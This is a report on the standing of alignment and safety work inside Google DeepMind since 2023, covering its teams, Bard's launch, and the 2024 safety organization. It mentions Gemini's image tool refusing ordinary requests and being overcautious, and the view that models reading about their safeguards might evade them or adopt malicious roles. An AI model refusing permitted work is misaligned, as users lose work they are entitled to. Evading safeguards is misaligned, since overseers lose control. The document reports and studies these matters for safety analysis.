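# The standing of alignment research inside Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger

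## The laboratory, the teams and how standing can be judged

Google created Google DeepMind, its artificial intelligence laboratory, in April 2023 by merging two research groups it already owned, DeepMind in London and the Google Brain team. The laboratory now builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and parts of its search engine. Some of its researchers work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than the people checking it. Their standing can be judged by whom they answer to, what resources they have, whether their work changes Gemini, and whether anyone has to listen when they object to a launch.

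### From two laboratories to one

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web's coverage of the merger. Its best-known systems were AlphaGo, which beat the strongest human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain, a team within Google Research, the company's wider research division. Brain researchers helped invent the transformer, the neural network design used in nearly every current language model.

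On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, combined the two groups into a single unit under Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) reported the move as an effort to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In *Google DeepMind*, a note to employees that Google also made public, Pichai and Hassabis named Dean chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and working across both the new unit and Google Research. Dean's first big project was to be a series of powerful models handling several kinds of data, which became Gemini. Google Research remained separate under James Manyika and kept, among other things, the work Google calls responsible AI.

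Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that the unit needed to work faster and simplify how it made decisions. He brought Eli Collins into his leadership team as head of product. Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was also to lead a new Scientific Board overseeing the direction of research. Hassabis promised to build general AI "safely and responsibly" but named no head of safety. The omission is weak evidence of safety's standing, because a welcome note need not list every role and because Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder with a long interest in safety, was to help choose the board. Still, product was represented by name in the leadership team from the start. Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chair and Kavukcuoglu took over (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*).

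### The safety staff at the merger

Since 2016, DeepMind had employed a technical safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. By 2022 the work had split between two teams. The Alignment team came up with approaches, and the Scalable Alignment team tried to make the promising ones work on the strongest models available.

Rohin Shah led the Alignment team, which worked mainly to prevent AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes. The team ran many small projects at once, and its members had considerable freedom in choosing them. A researcher had to persuade a manager that a project would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) about as well as the alternatives, and then find enough colleagues willing to join. By early 2023 the team's projects included mechanistic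 interpretability, which means trying to work out from a network's internals how it reaches its answers, and tests of whether models could do dangerous things if someone trained them to try.

Scalable Alignment, under Geoffrey Irving, had fewer and larger projects. The team began with a problem in how assistants are usually trained, which is that the people judging a model's answers miss subtle errors and will miss more as models come to know more than they do. Its remedy was to have models criticize themselves. In one version, called debate, two AI agents argue against each other before a human judge, and training rewards the winner, which encourages each agent to expose the other's mistakes. The team did not think this was enough, because a model might give a respectable explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer. The researchers therefore also wanted methods for tying explanations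 to the reasoning that produced the answer. They also attacked their own models, a practice called red-teaming, to find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use.

The two teams were small. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on the Alignment team, put their combined size at about 20 to 25 full-time staff in online comments from around 2022, excluding a separate group on strategy and governance. She said they could make recommendations about projects but could not shut one down. She doubted that fully binding power was possible anyway, since people determined to pursue a project could leave and start their own company. She thought it was harder to persuade one's own leadership than to persuade alignment researchers at another organization. To illustrate, she supposed that an outside group had a 50% chance of influencing a laboratory's alignment team, and that the team had a 20% chance of influencing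 its own laboratory. Those figures were not measured, but she made the comparison as someone whose own job involved trying to influence her laboratory.

Shah's account was similar. In an interview published seven weeks after the merger (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*), he said he spent much of his time on outreach to colleagues, trying to get alignment built into DeepMind's idea of its core priorities. He expected most of his impact to come from advising a laboratory, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. He also thought commercial pressure was starting to support his work, because getting a capable model to behave well had become the bottleneck to selling useful products.

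### How Google makes and releases a Gemini model

A Gemini model begins with pre-training. A neural network contains billions of numbers, called weights, and in pre-training a computer repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of a very large body of material. For a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind listed that material as web documents, code, images, audio and video, and said its preparation included removing duplicates and filtering for safety. A safety researcher can intervene at this stage by changing the training material.

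Shah told the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours that expert opinion on what training data should include had already reversed once. The host, Robert Wiblin, dates this second interview to 4 December 2025. Two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding plenty of alignment research so that the model could help with such research later. By late 2025, the prevailing view was that developers should filter it out, because a model that has read a lot about malicious AI might adopt that role, and a model that has read about its own safeguards might find them easier to evade.

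Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Google DeepMind trains the network further on instructions paired with good responses, people's preferences between responses, and examples of tool use. Safety researchers can add examples of the right behaviour or change what earns a reward. Small changes at this stage can have large effects on how a model is inclined to act, so it is the natural place to work on alignment but also an awkward one. Gemini is a single set of weights, and Shah reckons it has to satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, from following instructions to running fast to speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly upset some of the other requirements, so whoever proposes it has to show that the model still meets them all.

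Testing overlaps with training and continues up to release. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had run both "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" on one Gemini model before releasing it. Safety researchers can write the tests and decide which scores should cause alarm. Some tests measure what a model could do, such as helping with a weapon, and others measure what it tends to do. Shah thinks tendencies can shift a lot from one model to the next and need checking before release. He thinks capabilities grow smoothly enough that a recent result on an earlier model, with a safety margin, is often enough. He also thinks tying every test to a launch rewards quick tests over good ones, because companies keep launch schedules short.

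Once somebody decides to release the model, Google places filters around it, which are separate programs that catch certain requests or answers. Shah calls these the main tool for reacting to problems after release, because engineers can aim a filter at a particular kind of prompt without changing the model's weights, though filters can't fix some problems. Google also publishes a model card, which describes the model and its tests, and for its most capable models a frontier safety report, which assesses severe risks. Launches to Google's own staff matter too, and Shah expects a misaligned model to have more opportunity to cause harm inside the company, where it has permissions, than outside.

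### Today's harms and severe future risks

"Safety" at Google covers two kinds of work. One deals with harms that models can already cause. Shah gives the examples of a model helping a user write a suicide note or inciting violence. He says Google tests for these before any launch and holds the model back if the results are bad enough. In 2023 DeepMind also had people working on fairness, bias, privacy and disinformation. Testers can measure much of this by sending a model thousands of prompts and counting the bad replies.

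The other kind of work concerns catastrophes that have not happened, so counting is not much help. They might come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from misalignment, where the model itself pursues a goal nobody intended. In its severe-risk report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind built scenarios of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from published literature, case studies and expert judgement. It called its estimates of the harm "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical data.

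Product safety and alignment research share many techniques, since both involve getting a model to behave as intended, but their politics probably differ. A chatbot that encourages self-harm causes a scandal within a week, so product managers will want it fixed. Alignment research addresses risks such as an AI takeover, which customers have not complained about. This difference makes announcements about safety hard to interpret. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind. The laboratory gained safety staff, but not necessarily anyone who worked on alignment. Model cards are a little clearer. Google DeepMind's July 2026 card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, has a section on "ethics and content safety" and lists protections under "Frontier Safety" separately.

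### Four tests of standing

Reporting lines are the easiest to look up. Company announcements, job notices and press reports show who manages whom, and so how many people stand between a safety researcher and whoever makes the decision. But titles can mislead. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the August 2026 change as formalizing a shift away from daily management, and Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, wrote that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory in practice. A safety researcher with a short reporting line to Hassabis in 2025 may therefore have been further from the decisions than it appeared.

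People and compute (the processing time on specialized chips that experiments need) show what the company is willing to spend. Outsiders can count the names on papers, but this misses anyone who spent the year working on Gemini without publishing. For total headcount, they mostly rely on estimates from staff, such as Krakovna's. Compute is even harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips and have to go by whether researchers say they are short of them.

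The effect of alignment research on the trained model is the sign of standing that outsiders can best investigate themselves, because they can question the public versions of Gemini and compare one with the next. Model cards also help. Google intends them to cover a model's known limitations, mitigations and safety performance, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), though the company writes them and may revise them later. Neither testing nor model cards establish what caused a change. If a new Gemini refuses a request that the old one granted, the cause may be the alignment researchers' work, a product team's work or a side effect of different data. Settling the question takes a technical paper that names both the method and the model, or an account from somebody who was there. A paper that doesn't name the model shows only that the team did the research.

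Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team's role in launches is advisory, and that if Pichai disagrees with a recommendation, Pichai's decision stands. (He disliked the question, which he thought treated safety staff as the company's adversaries.) It is unclear how often this advice changes Google's decisions. Written policies show what Google intends to do, and comparing release dates with the dates of safety documents gives some idea of what it does. For example, Fortune found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was in use in April 2025 without a model card. But a late document doesn't prove that testing was late, and outsiders can't distinguish a launch that safety staff delayed by two weeks from one that Google had always planned for that day.

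Members of the safety teams are the best-informed sources on these questions, and they know things no outsider can find out. But they work for the company, have to keep some information confidential and want to recruit. Several of the fullest public descriptions of their teams are recruitment notices. Colleagues who lost faith in Google DeepMind may no longer be there to give a different account. Shah says that his opinions are his own, and he recommends outside auditors partly because people in companies have biases.

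Such testimony deserves more weight when it doesn't flatter the speaker's employer. When Shah says that he trusts Google's public statements about safety more than those of its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic, he is praising his employer, and a careful listener will want to see documents. His remark that outsiders would do best to think of AI companies as apathetic, able to do only a few things for safety at a time, is more credible because it flatters no company. It still doesn't deserve full weight, since a company making slow progress would also like people to believe that it cares but finds the work difficult. Shah was also describing the laboratory as it stood in December 2025, eight months before Kavukcuoglu formally took charge.

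## Google's response to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than five months before Google merged its two laboratories. Critics of Google's response tend to treat three complaints as one: that it launched products faster, that it weakened its reviews of the harms AI products already cause, and that long-term alignment research lost ground. Google could have launched products faster without the other two happening. The reviewers in question worked for Google itself, in a group called Responsible Innovation that checked products against the company's published AI principles. Shah's and Irving's alignment researchers worked at DeepMind, so a setback for the reviewers doesn't necessarily mean that alignment research suffered.

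### The code red

Google had been cautious with chatbots. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people told the New York Times (April 2023, reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, who later joined Google DeepMind's research leadership, said in an interview that it would not yet be responsible for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

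In December 2022 the Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", roughly a call for all hands. 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* relayed the report that Pichai had reassigned teams in research and other departments to build AI prototypes and products for a company conference expected in May. It is unclear who used the phrase "code red". The Times later wrote that Pichai declared it. Pichai said the words weren't his, but Fortune (2023) noted that he didn't deny it had happened.

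Better evidence came in January 2023, when the Times reviewed an internal slide presentation and spoke to two unnamed people who knew the plans. The Times reported, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted, that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google had set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve products more quickly. The company also planned to find ways for teams building AI to review their own work, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing products.

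According to the slides, Google would put accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation first in the search demonstration. For other products it would lower its standards and try to curb hateful, dangerous or false material rather than prevent it, for example by blocking certain words. Google sought to loosen reviews even though, in an analysis it had compiled, its tools for spotting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content scored worse than OpenAI's reported figures in every category.

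Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, replied that the company tests its AI internally to make sure it is helpful and safe, and considers its broader effects on society. In the remarks the Times printed, she neither confirmed nor denied the fast track. The slides are strong evidence that Google meant to launch faster and review less strictly, because employees prepared them for colleagues rather than the public. But they describe only plans, and the Times cautioned that the consequences were not yet clear. They also have little bearing on alignment research, since the presentation was about products and the main risks Google listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust.

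The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) published a weaker report that month, based on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, some of them anonymous, about pressure to move faster and perhaps dismiss safety concerns. It adds little about Google in particular because it draws on so few people across two companies.

### The objections to Bard

Bard was Google's answer to ChatGPT. Pressure to release such products reached reviewers through the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives that included Jeff Dean and Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer. At a meeting after ChatGPT's release, Walker told the panel that Pichai was pushing hard to get Google's AI out. Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, attended and later described the meeting to her staff. In a recording of her remarks that the Times reviewed, she summed up Walker's message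 as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." She also said that some executives had promised to maintain safety standards. Because the recording is of Gennai's account, it is only secondhand evidence of what Walker said.

Bloomberg published its own investigation in April 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers, most of them unnamed. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), the version published by Insurance Journal, describes a December 2022 meeting in which Gennai discussed with her team how Google scores products on their readiness for release. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch. This was a loose remark rather than a written rule, but Gennai was in charge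 of the reviews.

Employees who tried Bard before its release were often appalled. One reported that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its scuba advice could cause serious injury or death. Bloomberg saw screenshots of these discussions. In February 2023 an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in a post pleading with Google not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the post.

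In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation recommending that Google block the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and said it had limited the release because of these debates.

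Without both versions of the document, an outsider can't tell whether Gennai softened it. But by her own account, the people who examined Bard for harm had no say in whether Google launched it, because the company called it an experiment. Unnamed employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of a product described that way.

Google clearly sped up its launches after ChatGPT came out. It had held back its chatbot Meena in 2020, but it released Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT.

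### How far the reviews weakened

Bloomberg's sources also described Google's ethics staff as disempowered and demoralized, and said the staff had been told not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs, although Google had promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics staff. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees said that Google had run sufficient safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

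Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children. Google gave a different account in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), stating that it reviewed all generative AI projects against its principles and that the number of reviews had more than doubled that year to over 500.

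Both accounts could be accurate. The employees were speaking in April about AI products in general, and Google was writing at the end of the year about generative AI. Google may have made reviews compulsory between those dates, perhaps partly because of the bad press. Still, the number of reviews doesn't show how thorough they were or how often they stopped a project, and Google published no figure for rejected projects. A company launching far more AI products would also need more reviews just to cover the same share of them.

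The trouble also predates ChatGPT. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the turning point came when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021. One former employee recalled managers complaining that fairness research got in the way of "real work". Competition further weakened the already weak position of ethics work. The January slides and Gennai's remark about fairness scores are better evidence of this than the general complaints about morale, which Google could answer with equally general assurances.

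### The reasons for the merger

Insurance Journal ran Bloomberg's article on 20 April 2023, the day Pichai announced the merger. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT in his note to staff. Reporters inferred that Google merged the laboratories to keep up with rivals, though the timing supports them. Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months", so the planning began closer to the time of the code red.

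Pichai and Hassabis gave speed and safety as reasons for the merger, but were much clearer about speed. They said that one focused team with Google's computing power behind it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". They also promised safer systems, without explaining how a merger would produce them. Hassabis came closest in his own note, where he argued that building general AI safely means solving some very hard scientific and engineering problems, and that the unit therefore had to speed up. An alignment researcher could agree that safety depends on solving those problems and still worry about speeding up.

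A year later, Pichai listed the merger among changes meant to "simplify our structure and improve velocity and execution", and credited it with helping to accelerate Gemini. The merger is therefore good evidence for faster launches but poor evidence about alignment research, which moved into the new unit with the rest of DeepMind. The responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research, which put them further from the people building the models.

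### The mood among alignment researchers

Shah's interview with Wiblin and Harris, published in June 2023, is the best evidence from inside the research team. The conversation may predate the merger, because Shah and Wiblin discuss GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, as fresh news. Shah said the laboratory was taking his subject more seriously. Some colleagues had come to DeepMind for interesting machine learning and had given AGI little thought. Now that AGI felt closer, they were more receptive to arguments about risk, which he found "fairly vindicating". He also saw growing interest in his colleagues' work on present harms.

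Shah's account is close to the opposite of what Google's ethics staff were telling Bloomberg around the same time, partly because DeepMind and Google Research were different workplaces. Shah was also describing his colleagues' interest rather than the power that concerned Bloomberg's sources, and colleagues can find a researcher's warnings fascinating and still launch the product. He warned that DeepMind was too big and varied for him to have a good picture of how it had changed. He saw more anxiety than excitement, but partly because anxious people came to the safety team's chat channels to ask what anyone was going to do.

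He was not a cheerleader for the race. He said he would favour the whole world slowing down if someone could enforce it, and that many colleagues agreed, including some outside the teams focused on existential risk. But he also gave a reason why faster progress might not hurt alignment research. Much of that research goes better with stronger models. A model that criticizes another model's answers, for instance, gives better criticism if it is more capable. Shah raised this as an argument against the six-month pause that an open letter had proposed that March. If chips, algorithms and investment kept improving during a pause, researchers might lose time with the next generation of models without delaying the dangerous ones. (He called this plausible, no more.)

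Google's race to build Gemini gives its alignment researchers better models to study, but they have less time to finish their work if the race brings dangerous systems sooner.

The press reports of 2022 and 2023 don't show that alignment research at DeepMind lost ground. None of the critics they name worked on alignment there, and none of the decisions they describe took staff or computing away from it. Bloomberg observed that when Google's managers discussed ethics in public, they tended to talk about an all-powerful future technology rather than everyday harms, a habit some in the field regard as marketing. Such talk doesn't show that Google funded work on future risks. Still, the evidence from 2023 that alignment research lost ground is thin, and Shah's testimony mildly suggests the opposite.

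### Responsible Innovation and the Gemini images

Google reported in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* that it had expanded Responsible Innovation, its review team, and placed it in a company-wide compliance office. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google had split up the team. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Gennai, the team's founder, had left it, and 90% of its members had moved to the trust and safety team within the global affairs division. The change led employees to question whether Google would keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

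Google had already given a more favourable explanation in its 2023 progress report, saying that it was spreading this work across functions and building AI reviews into its ordinary system for managing business risk so that they could keep up with the number of products. Some product divisions had developed their own review processes in coordination with the central teams. That resembles the plan in the January 2023 slides to have AI teams review their own work, although Google Cloud, at least, had its own process by April 2023. A reviewer who works closely with a product team can catch problems earlier, but may find it harder to say no to that team. The split is solid evidence that Google broke up its central group of reviewers, but only suggestive evidence that the reviews got worse.

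In early February 2024 Google added image generation, including images of people, to the Gemini app. Users found that it showed people of implausible ethnicities in historical scenes, including as Nazi-era German soldiers, and refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan acknowledged that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He wrote that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become more cautious than intended.

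The episode is documented mainly by Google's own admissions. It does not fit well with the charge that Google had stopped caring about present harms, because much of the trouble came from a clumsy attempt to prevent one of them, biased pictures. It does suggest inadequate testing before launch. In the 2023 progress report, Google described weighing the benefits of realistic generated images of people to small businesses against the risks, chiefly deepfakes and misinformation rather than the kind of failure that embarrassed it. It had decided to offer the technology with strict testing and guardrails.

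Google responded by tightening its procedures. In a memo to staff that Semafor published, Pichai promised structural changes, better launch processes and more testing, including red-teaming. When he moved the Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in April 2024, he said Google was also standardizing its requirements for launching AI features, which implies that they had varied. If reviews of present harms weakened in 2023, some of them probably recovered in 2024. The alignment teams had little to do with these changes, though Google DeepMind announced a new organization for AI safety and alignment in the same month as the image failure.

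The recovery may not have lasted. In August 2026 Google was preparing to move a roughly 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). People inside the company worried that the team would lose some independence and become worse at identifying risks in new models.

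### Sergey Brin's memo

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, had largely stayed away from its daily business since 2019. At Pichai's invitation, both men returned for several meetings in December 2022 and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. In late February 2025, The New York Times reported that Brin had sent the Gemini staff a memo recommending that they come to the office at least every weekday and describing 60 hours a week as the "sweet spot" for productivity. He wrote that the final race to AGI was under way. The Verge reported another passage, in which he complained that filters had overrun Google's products and said the company could not keep building "nanny products" and should trust its users. The memo did not change Google's official rule of three office days a week.

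Brin clearly wanted speed, but his complaint about filters is harder to interpret. Filters can block harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and after the image episode Google itself admitted that its model refused too much. Removing bad filters would improve the product without making anyone less safe, but a founder's impatience could also make it harder for reviewers to defend good filters.

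Brin also did not ask anyone to cut alignment research, which mostly concerns the model's own behavior rather than the filters around it. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro a month after the memo and published the safety documents late, but no public evidence links the delay to Brin.

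## The new safety organization of 2024

In February 2024, Google DeepMind announced the AI Safety and Alignment organization, led by Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Hassabis had named no head of safety when he welcomed staff to the merged laboratory in April 2023. The organization combined existing safety teams with new groups of researchers and engineers who specialized in generative AI. Its work ranged from stopping Gemini giving bad medical advice to preparing for AGI.

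### Doubts about the announcement

Most of the organization's teams would build safeguards into current and future Gemini models. Their early priorities included child safety, medical advice and bias. A new team would work on AGI safety. Its purpose resembled that of Superalignment, a team OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people.

Irving's Scalable Alignment team in London was already working on much the same problem, and Google DeepMind said little about why it wanted another team. The new team was in the United States, close to Google's headquarters. Perhaps Google wanted AGI safety researchers to work near the people responsible for its products. That would help researchers who hoped to influence Gemini, but it would also suit Google if it wanted to look responsible while trying to catch up with its rivals.

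Reporters had some reason to suspect that the new organization was a public relations move. Given the right prompt, Gemini would write deceptive material about the coming US presidential election, and politicians were complaining about how easily such tools produced disinformation. Google advertised jobs in the organization but would not say how many people it meant to hire. Hiring was an obvious thing to ask about because a company can easily put existing teams under a new name.

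In hindsight, some of the suspicion looks too harsh. Bad publicity may have prompted the announcement, but Google followed it with hiring and a policy. The AGI team grew by 37% between January and August 2024, by its own count. Dragan had said in February that Google DeepMind would "soon" commit to a framework for evaluating the risks of its models, and Google published the Frontier Safety Framework in May.

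Dragan expected some help from better training data, models that could tell when they were unsure, and monitoring of models in use. But she said nobody yet knew how to be confident that a model wouldn't misbehave in cases too rare for testers to find, which might turn up once the public was using it.

### Dragan's route to Google DeepMind

Dragan came to alignment through robotics. Her doctoral research was about robots that work out what people want and make their own goals clear. In a biographical note, she describes alignment as one of the core problems her Berkeley laboratory has worked on since it opened. Designers usually train a robot by specifying a reward for it to maximize. If they leave something out, the robot can do exactly what it was told and still cause harm. Her laboratory instead had machines learn the reward from several kinds of human feedback and account for the possibility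 that they had learned it incorrectly.

Post-training is similar, since Google DeepMind trains Gemini partly on people's preferences between responses. Dragan drew the connection in *What to optimize for*, the abstract of a talk she gave in July 2025. She said she had believed since graduate school that what a system should optimize was a deeper and harder question than how to optimize it, and that this experience was now useful in making Gemini helpful and safe.

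Dragan was an unusual choice to oversee a team preparing for AGI. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, she wrote that she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI anytime soon. She still worried about catastrophe, because she thought that even a capable system with a narrow purpose could have disastrous side effects if its designers specified the wrong goal. Somebody who holds that view can take severe risks seriously without first settling when AGI will arrive. The statement lists only her Berkeley post, so it probably predates her job at Google, and she may have changed her mind.

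The doubts about her in February 2024 were more practical. She would reportedly split her time between Google DeepMind and Berkeley, which seemed a poor arrangement for someone whose organization would study how AI might help terrorists or destabilize society. She replied that the two jobs complemented each other. According to her biographical note, also undated, she is on leave from Berkeley to run the organization. Professors on leave often still supervise students, so the two descriptions may be compatible, but the leave suggests that Google DeepMind became her main job.

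Press coverage also brought up her consulting for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, which was struggling at the time. This was a weak objection. A consultant isn't responsible for every collision, and few alignment researchers had experience comparable to hers. Over six years, she had helped Waymo plan how to deploy a system that relied increasingly on machine learning and could kill people if it failed.

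### The structure in August 2024

By August 2024 the AGI team was calling itself AGI Safety and Alignment (ASAT). Its members described it as the main team at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk, and said it had evolved from the group that did this work before. The "new" team of February was therefore partly the earlier group, enlarged and renamed. ASAT's members did not list Scalable Alignment as a separate team, but ASAT had a subteam for scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check themselves. Irving's researchers had worked on that problem, so Google DeepMind had probably combined the teams to remove the duplication.

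ASAT had two parts, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment researched how to make advanced systems pursue the right goals, and included the interpretability and scalable oversight subteams. Frontier Safety tried to anticipate dangerous capabilities in Google's strongest models and help the company prepare for them. It ran the tests for these capabilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework. In its first months it concentrated on misuse but also began work on misalignment.

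Besides ASAT, Dragan's organization had two parts. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the Gemini models then in use. Voices of All in Alignment looked for alignment techniques that would respect differences in people's values and viewpoints, since an assistant with a very large number of users can't simply adopt the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

Dragan, Shah, Dave Orr and Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, led ASAT together, and Dragan also ran the whole organization. Shane Legg was ASAT's "executive sponsor", which in most companies means a senior figure who speaks up for a group without managing it day to day. A co-founder's backing can get a team a hearing, but the title doesn't by itself give control over budgets or launches. Dragan said that Legg and Hassabis had both been keen to recruit her.

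This arrangement was clearer than the one Krakovna had described around 2022, when two small teams tried to persuade a laboratory that could ignore them. Alignment researchers now had a manager who worked only on safety and was also responsible for how the current product behaved, but the team could still only make recommendations.

### ASAT and Gemini Safety

The two teams worked on different problems. Gemini Safety got existing techniques working in a product. It did a lot of automated red-teaming, for example, in which software generates attacks on a model that people would otherwise invent. Most of this work was operational and didn't suit academic papers, and Google DeepMind seldom published it. Anyone who judges the laboratory's safety effort by its papers will therefore see much more of ASAT's work than of Gemini Safety's.

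ASAT mostly worked on problems that would be more serious in future models than in current ones. In August 2024 an outside reader asked why the team's main focus wasn't practical safety work on current models, such as finding attacks and training the model to resist them. A team member answered that most of the work of making a product safe has little to do with the problems AGI safety researchers study, especially misalignment. The member guessed that ASAT's research would go about ten times slower if the team did only practical work.

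The member still wanted ASAT to do some practical safety work, because dealing with real products reveals problems nobody would have thought of, and because researchers will eventually have to put their methods into practice and might as well learn how. ASAT contributed to practical safety. Its researchers were also working on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. The team drew no sharp line between its own work and Gemini Safety's.

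Dragan put more weight on what the two kinds of work had in common. When she took the job, she said that on the technical side, protections against present harms and against catastrophes "often blur together", and that progress on either helps with the other. Her view and the ASAT member's don't flatly contradict each other, since techniques can overlap even if most of the daily work doesn't, but the two would probably disagree about whom to hire for a single open post. Dragan's view implies that hiring somebody to improve the current Gemini also helps with alignment, while the ASAT member's implies that a laboratory could hire dozens of people for Gemini Safety and make very little progress on misalignment.

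Hiring for Gemini Safety has since moved towards ASAT's concerns. In an undated notice for a senior research scientist, Google DeepMind described filters, refusal training and similar guardrails as surface-level methods designed for single exchanges with a user. It judged them inadequate for agents, which are models that plan and act over long periods, and sought someone to develop training that would make Gemini "deeply safe and aligned". Applicants needed experience with frontier post-training. The new hire would join Gemini Safety and work closely with the AGI safety team and the people who run Gemini's post-training.

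Gemini Safety was therefore looking for somebody who already knew how to train the strongest models. ASAT's research in 2024 ranged from the theory of debate to the internals of neural networks, so it called for a wider mix of researchers, many of whom would not have needed that experience. The notice also gives some support to Dragan's view. A chatbot that can only write text has few ways to pursue a goal of its own, so developers rarely have to consider misalignment when making it safe to sell. An agent with access to a company's files has many more ways to do so, and customers will want to know that it won't misuse that access.

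### The Responsible AI teams

In April 2024, two months after the announcement, Pichai moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, saying he wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He was also moving Google Research's remaining model-building teams there, so the Responsible AI teams would otherwise have been studying models made by another division.

Pichai also mentioned that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety team, where the company was investing more in testing. He was probably referring to the Responsible Innovation reviewers, whom Google had dispersed that January. A spokesperson said at the time that their work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Within a few months, Google had moved some of its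 specialists in present harms closer to the teams that build models and others closer to the teams that police products.

It is unclear who the Responsible AI teams reported to once they arrived. Pichai didn't say that they would join Dragan's organization, and they weren't among the parts of it that ASAT's members listed four months later. Some individuals may have joined Gemini Safety. The teams probably had their own managers. If so, Google DeepMind had at least two groups working on safety, and Dragan, despite her title, led only one of them.

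This uncertainty matters more after the August 2026 decision to move the AI responsibility team into global affairs. That team may include the teams that arrived in 2024, or their successors, but the press reports don't establish this. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, the team studied chatbots' psychological effects on people and tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. The Frontier Safety half of ASAT had been testing for dangerous capabilities in 2024, so either that work had since moved to another team or several teams shared it. Sharing is quite likely, because Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that a separate team tested how persuasive Gemini is.

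Members of the responsibility team feared they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers and so fail to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and the company refused. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products".

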